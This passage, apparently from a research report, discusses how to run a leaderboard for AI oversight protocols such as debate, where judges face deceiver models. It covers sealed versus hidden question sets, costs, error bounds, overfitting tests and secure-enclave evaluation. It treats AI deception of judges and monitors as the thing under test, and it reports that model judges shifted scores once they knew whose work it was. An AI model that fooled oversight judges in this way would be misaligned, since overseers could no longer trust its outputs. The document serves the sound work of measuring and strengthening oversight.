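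Suppose 20 teams each send one submission a month to the hidden set for six months, or 120 submissions in all. Testing each submission against three deceivers on 1,000 questions takes 3,000 runs. At an assumed price of 10 cents a run, the six months cost $36,000. If the leaderboard published exact scores and the teams shared them, the majority vote could in the worst case gain 11 points from 120 submissions. The organiser therefore shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by at least 2 points. This margin is about two standard errors if the two versions get different results on a tenth of the questions.

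The final follows the rules that Cruz and Aji propose in *LLM Olympiad* (2026) for a sealed exam for language models. Before the season, the organiser publishes a hash of the encrypted sealed set. The hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered the questions. Teams submit their final protocols before anyone runs them on the set, and the same software runs them all. People who wrote questions may not compete. If the organiser finds a scoring error, it discloses the error, fixes it and reruns every entry. Cruz and Aji would also keep the task types secret, which this design does only in part.

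*ClawProBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents with a frozen holdout, adds two useful rules. The organiser decides in advance whether a team's best, average or latest run counts, and labels each entry by how much of the test its designers had seen.

The organiser should run the ten finalists on three new combinations:

- Sealed questions with hidden deceivers, to see whether scores depend on the particular questions (15,000 runs).
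- Hidden questions with sealed deceivers, to see whether they depend on the particular deceivers (20,000 runs).
- Sealed questions with sealed deceivers, for the final ranking (10,000 runs).

These cost $4,500 at the same price, much less than the season itself.

### What 500 sealed questions can settle

Because the finalists are fixed before the sealed set is opened, the simplest error bound applies. For ten finalists, 500 questions and 95% confidence, it is

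√( ln(2 × 10 / 0.05) / (2 × 500) ) = √(5.99 / 1,000) ≈ 0.077

Each finalist's score could therefore be off by up to 7.7 points. Two scores could be off in opposite directions, so by this bound alone, only a lead of more than 15 points would show which finalist is better. Running each question against two deceivers helps less than doubling the number of questions, because a judge who misunderstands a question will probably get it wrong both times.

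Paired comparisons can usually detect smaller differences because they ignore questions on which two protocols get the same result. If the protocols differ on a share q of n questions and are equally good overall, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about √(q/n). The table shows the lead, in percentage points, needed for significance at the 5% level on 500 questions. The last column adjusts for comparing all 45 pairs among ten finalists.

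| Questions with different results | One pair chosen in advance | All 45 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 20% | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 10.3 |

Pairing helps most when two protocols succeed and fail on nearly the same questions, as two versions of debate might. It helps little when their mistakes are unrelated or when the judge's verdicts change from run to run, though averaging several runs per question would reduce the noise from changing verdicts. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) develops a more elaborate method for fixed benchmarks that limits the chance of reporting any false lead among all the pairs.

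A sealed set can also contain too few informative cases. In *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026), researchers froze their methods, then opened a holdout once and scored it. The holdout had 30,720 cases for each forecasting period, but only five price spikes began in it, on three days. Two of the three hypotheses remained unconfirmed and the third went untested. The researchers concluded that their plan had overstated the holdout's statistical power. On an oversight leaderboard, the informative cases are the questions on which good protocols get different results. The organiser can use the hidden set to estimate how many of these the sealed set will contain, and enlarge the sealed set before closing it if necessary.

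Having only two sealed families of deceivers adds uncertainty. With the 8-point standard deviation between deceivers assumed earlier, the choice of families alone gives one protocol's lead over another a standard error of 5.7 points. The organiser should report the two results separately and name a winner only if one protocol leads against both families. Even such a lead is weak evidence, because if two protocols are equally good, one of them will still lead against both families about half the time. If the results don't separate the finalists, the organiser should declare a tie, much as *ClawProBench* gives no precise order for its holdout.

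### When to retire a question set

The gap between hidden and sealed results shows when the hidden questions have worn out. Each team's first submission makes a good reference point, because the team wrote it before seeing any hidden score. For the ten finalists, with the same hidden deceivers throughout, let

G = average gain from first to last submission on hidden questions − average gain on sealed questions

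If the finalists gained 9 points on the hidden questions and 3 on the sealed ones, G is 6, and two-thirds of their apparent progress didn't carry over. Using gains instead of raw scores also removes the effect of any difference in difficulty between the two sets. Testing the first submissions on the sealed questions adds 15,000 runs to the final, which cost $1,500.

G can be positive without any adaptive overfitting. If a team's first and last submissions get different results on a tenth of the questions, chance gives G a standard error of up to about 1.7 points. Choosing ten finalists by their hidden scores adds a little more, about 1.3 points if all 120 submissions were equally good. A threshold of 5 points allows for both, and leads to this rule:

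- Retire the hidden questions if G is above 5 points, if anyone leaks them, or after two seasons in any case.
- Publish the sealed questions after the final, and use them as the next season's open set.

The ranking can be unsound even when the value is below 5. One finalist could have overfitted by 4 points and the others not at all, and the average would barely move, so the organiser should also publish each finalist's own gap. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter also suggests comparing each protocol's private score with the score predicted from its public results. A protocol that does far worse than predicted has probably been tuned to the open questions, which is a reason to distrust that protocol but not to retire the hidden set.

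The same test has little power for deceivers. If designers' gains varied between families with a standard deviation of 4 points, comparing three hidden families with two sealed ones would have a standard error of 3.7 points, so only a gap of more than 7 points could be distinguished from chance. Replacing deceivers on a schedule is safer. After each final, the two sealed families could replace the two oldest in the open pool, and a separate team would build two new sealed families.

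The organiser would then need 500 new questions and two new families every season, plus 1,000 more questions at least every second season. Writing and checking these would probably cost more than running the tests.

### Replication, trust and slow feedback

Critics of closed benchmarks object that outsiders can't replicate results on questions they can't see, or find mistakes in the answers. Such mistakes can change a ranking. Cruz and Aji cite a corrected version of GSM8K on which Llama 405B made eight times as many errors as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although the two had tied on the original. Cruz and Aji propose keeping the questions secret only until the event is over, when the organiser would publish them with the code and results so anyone can check them. Sculley and colleagues argue that making a test hard to game matters more than making it exactly reproducible when the two conflict. They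 would have researchers repeat the procedure with new questions instead of rerunning the old ones. In the design above, outsiders would wait at most six months for the sealed questions but up to a year for the hidden ones, and a mistake could distort a whole season before anyone noticed. Independent auditors with access to both sets would reduce that risk.

Secrecy also requires people to trust the host, who could favour a friend or pass questions to a competitor. A published hash proves that the questions haven't changed, but it can't rule out a leak. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes that independent verifiers commit to their scores before they learn whose work they are scoring. In its pilot study, model judges changed some of their scores after learning whose work it was.

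Special hardware can further reduce the need for trust. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety questions inside a secure enclave, a computer that encrypts its own memory so that even its owner can't read it. Both sides first checked a signed record of the software on the machine. Google then supplied the model, the evaluators supplied their questions, and only overall results came out. The encryption added less than 5% computing overhead. Users still have to trust the chip maker's keys and closed firmware, and assume that the chip maker and the cloud company won't collude against them. Software bugs could also break the protection.

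This would be harder for an oversight leaderboard, because each run involves a judge, one or more debaters and a deceiver, possibly from different companies. All of these models would have to run inside enclaves, or the questions would reach some company's servers in readable form. It would be simpler to run models with downloadable weights on the organiser's own computers, but the results might not hold for the strongest closed models.

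The last objection is that coarse feedback slows research. A designer who learns only that a protocol has failed doesn't know whether the judge misread a quotation or believed a false calculation. The agents in Bertran and colleagues' experiments did as well without scores, but they were working on familiar machine learning problems. Fixing a debate protocol probably depends more on reading the arguments that fooled the judge. On the open questions, designers can read every transcript from five families of deceivers and run as many tests as they like. But they couldn't study failures that occur only against the hidden deceivers, which may be the most instructive ones, until the organiser retires those deceivers and publishes the transcripts.
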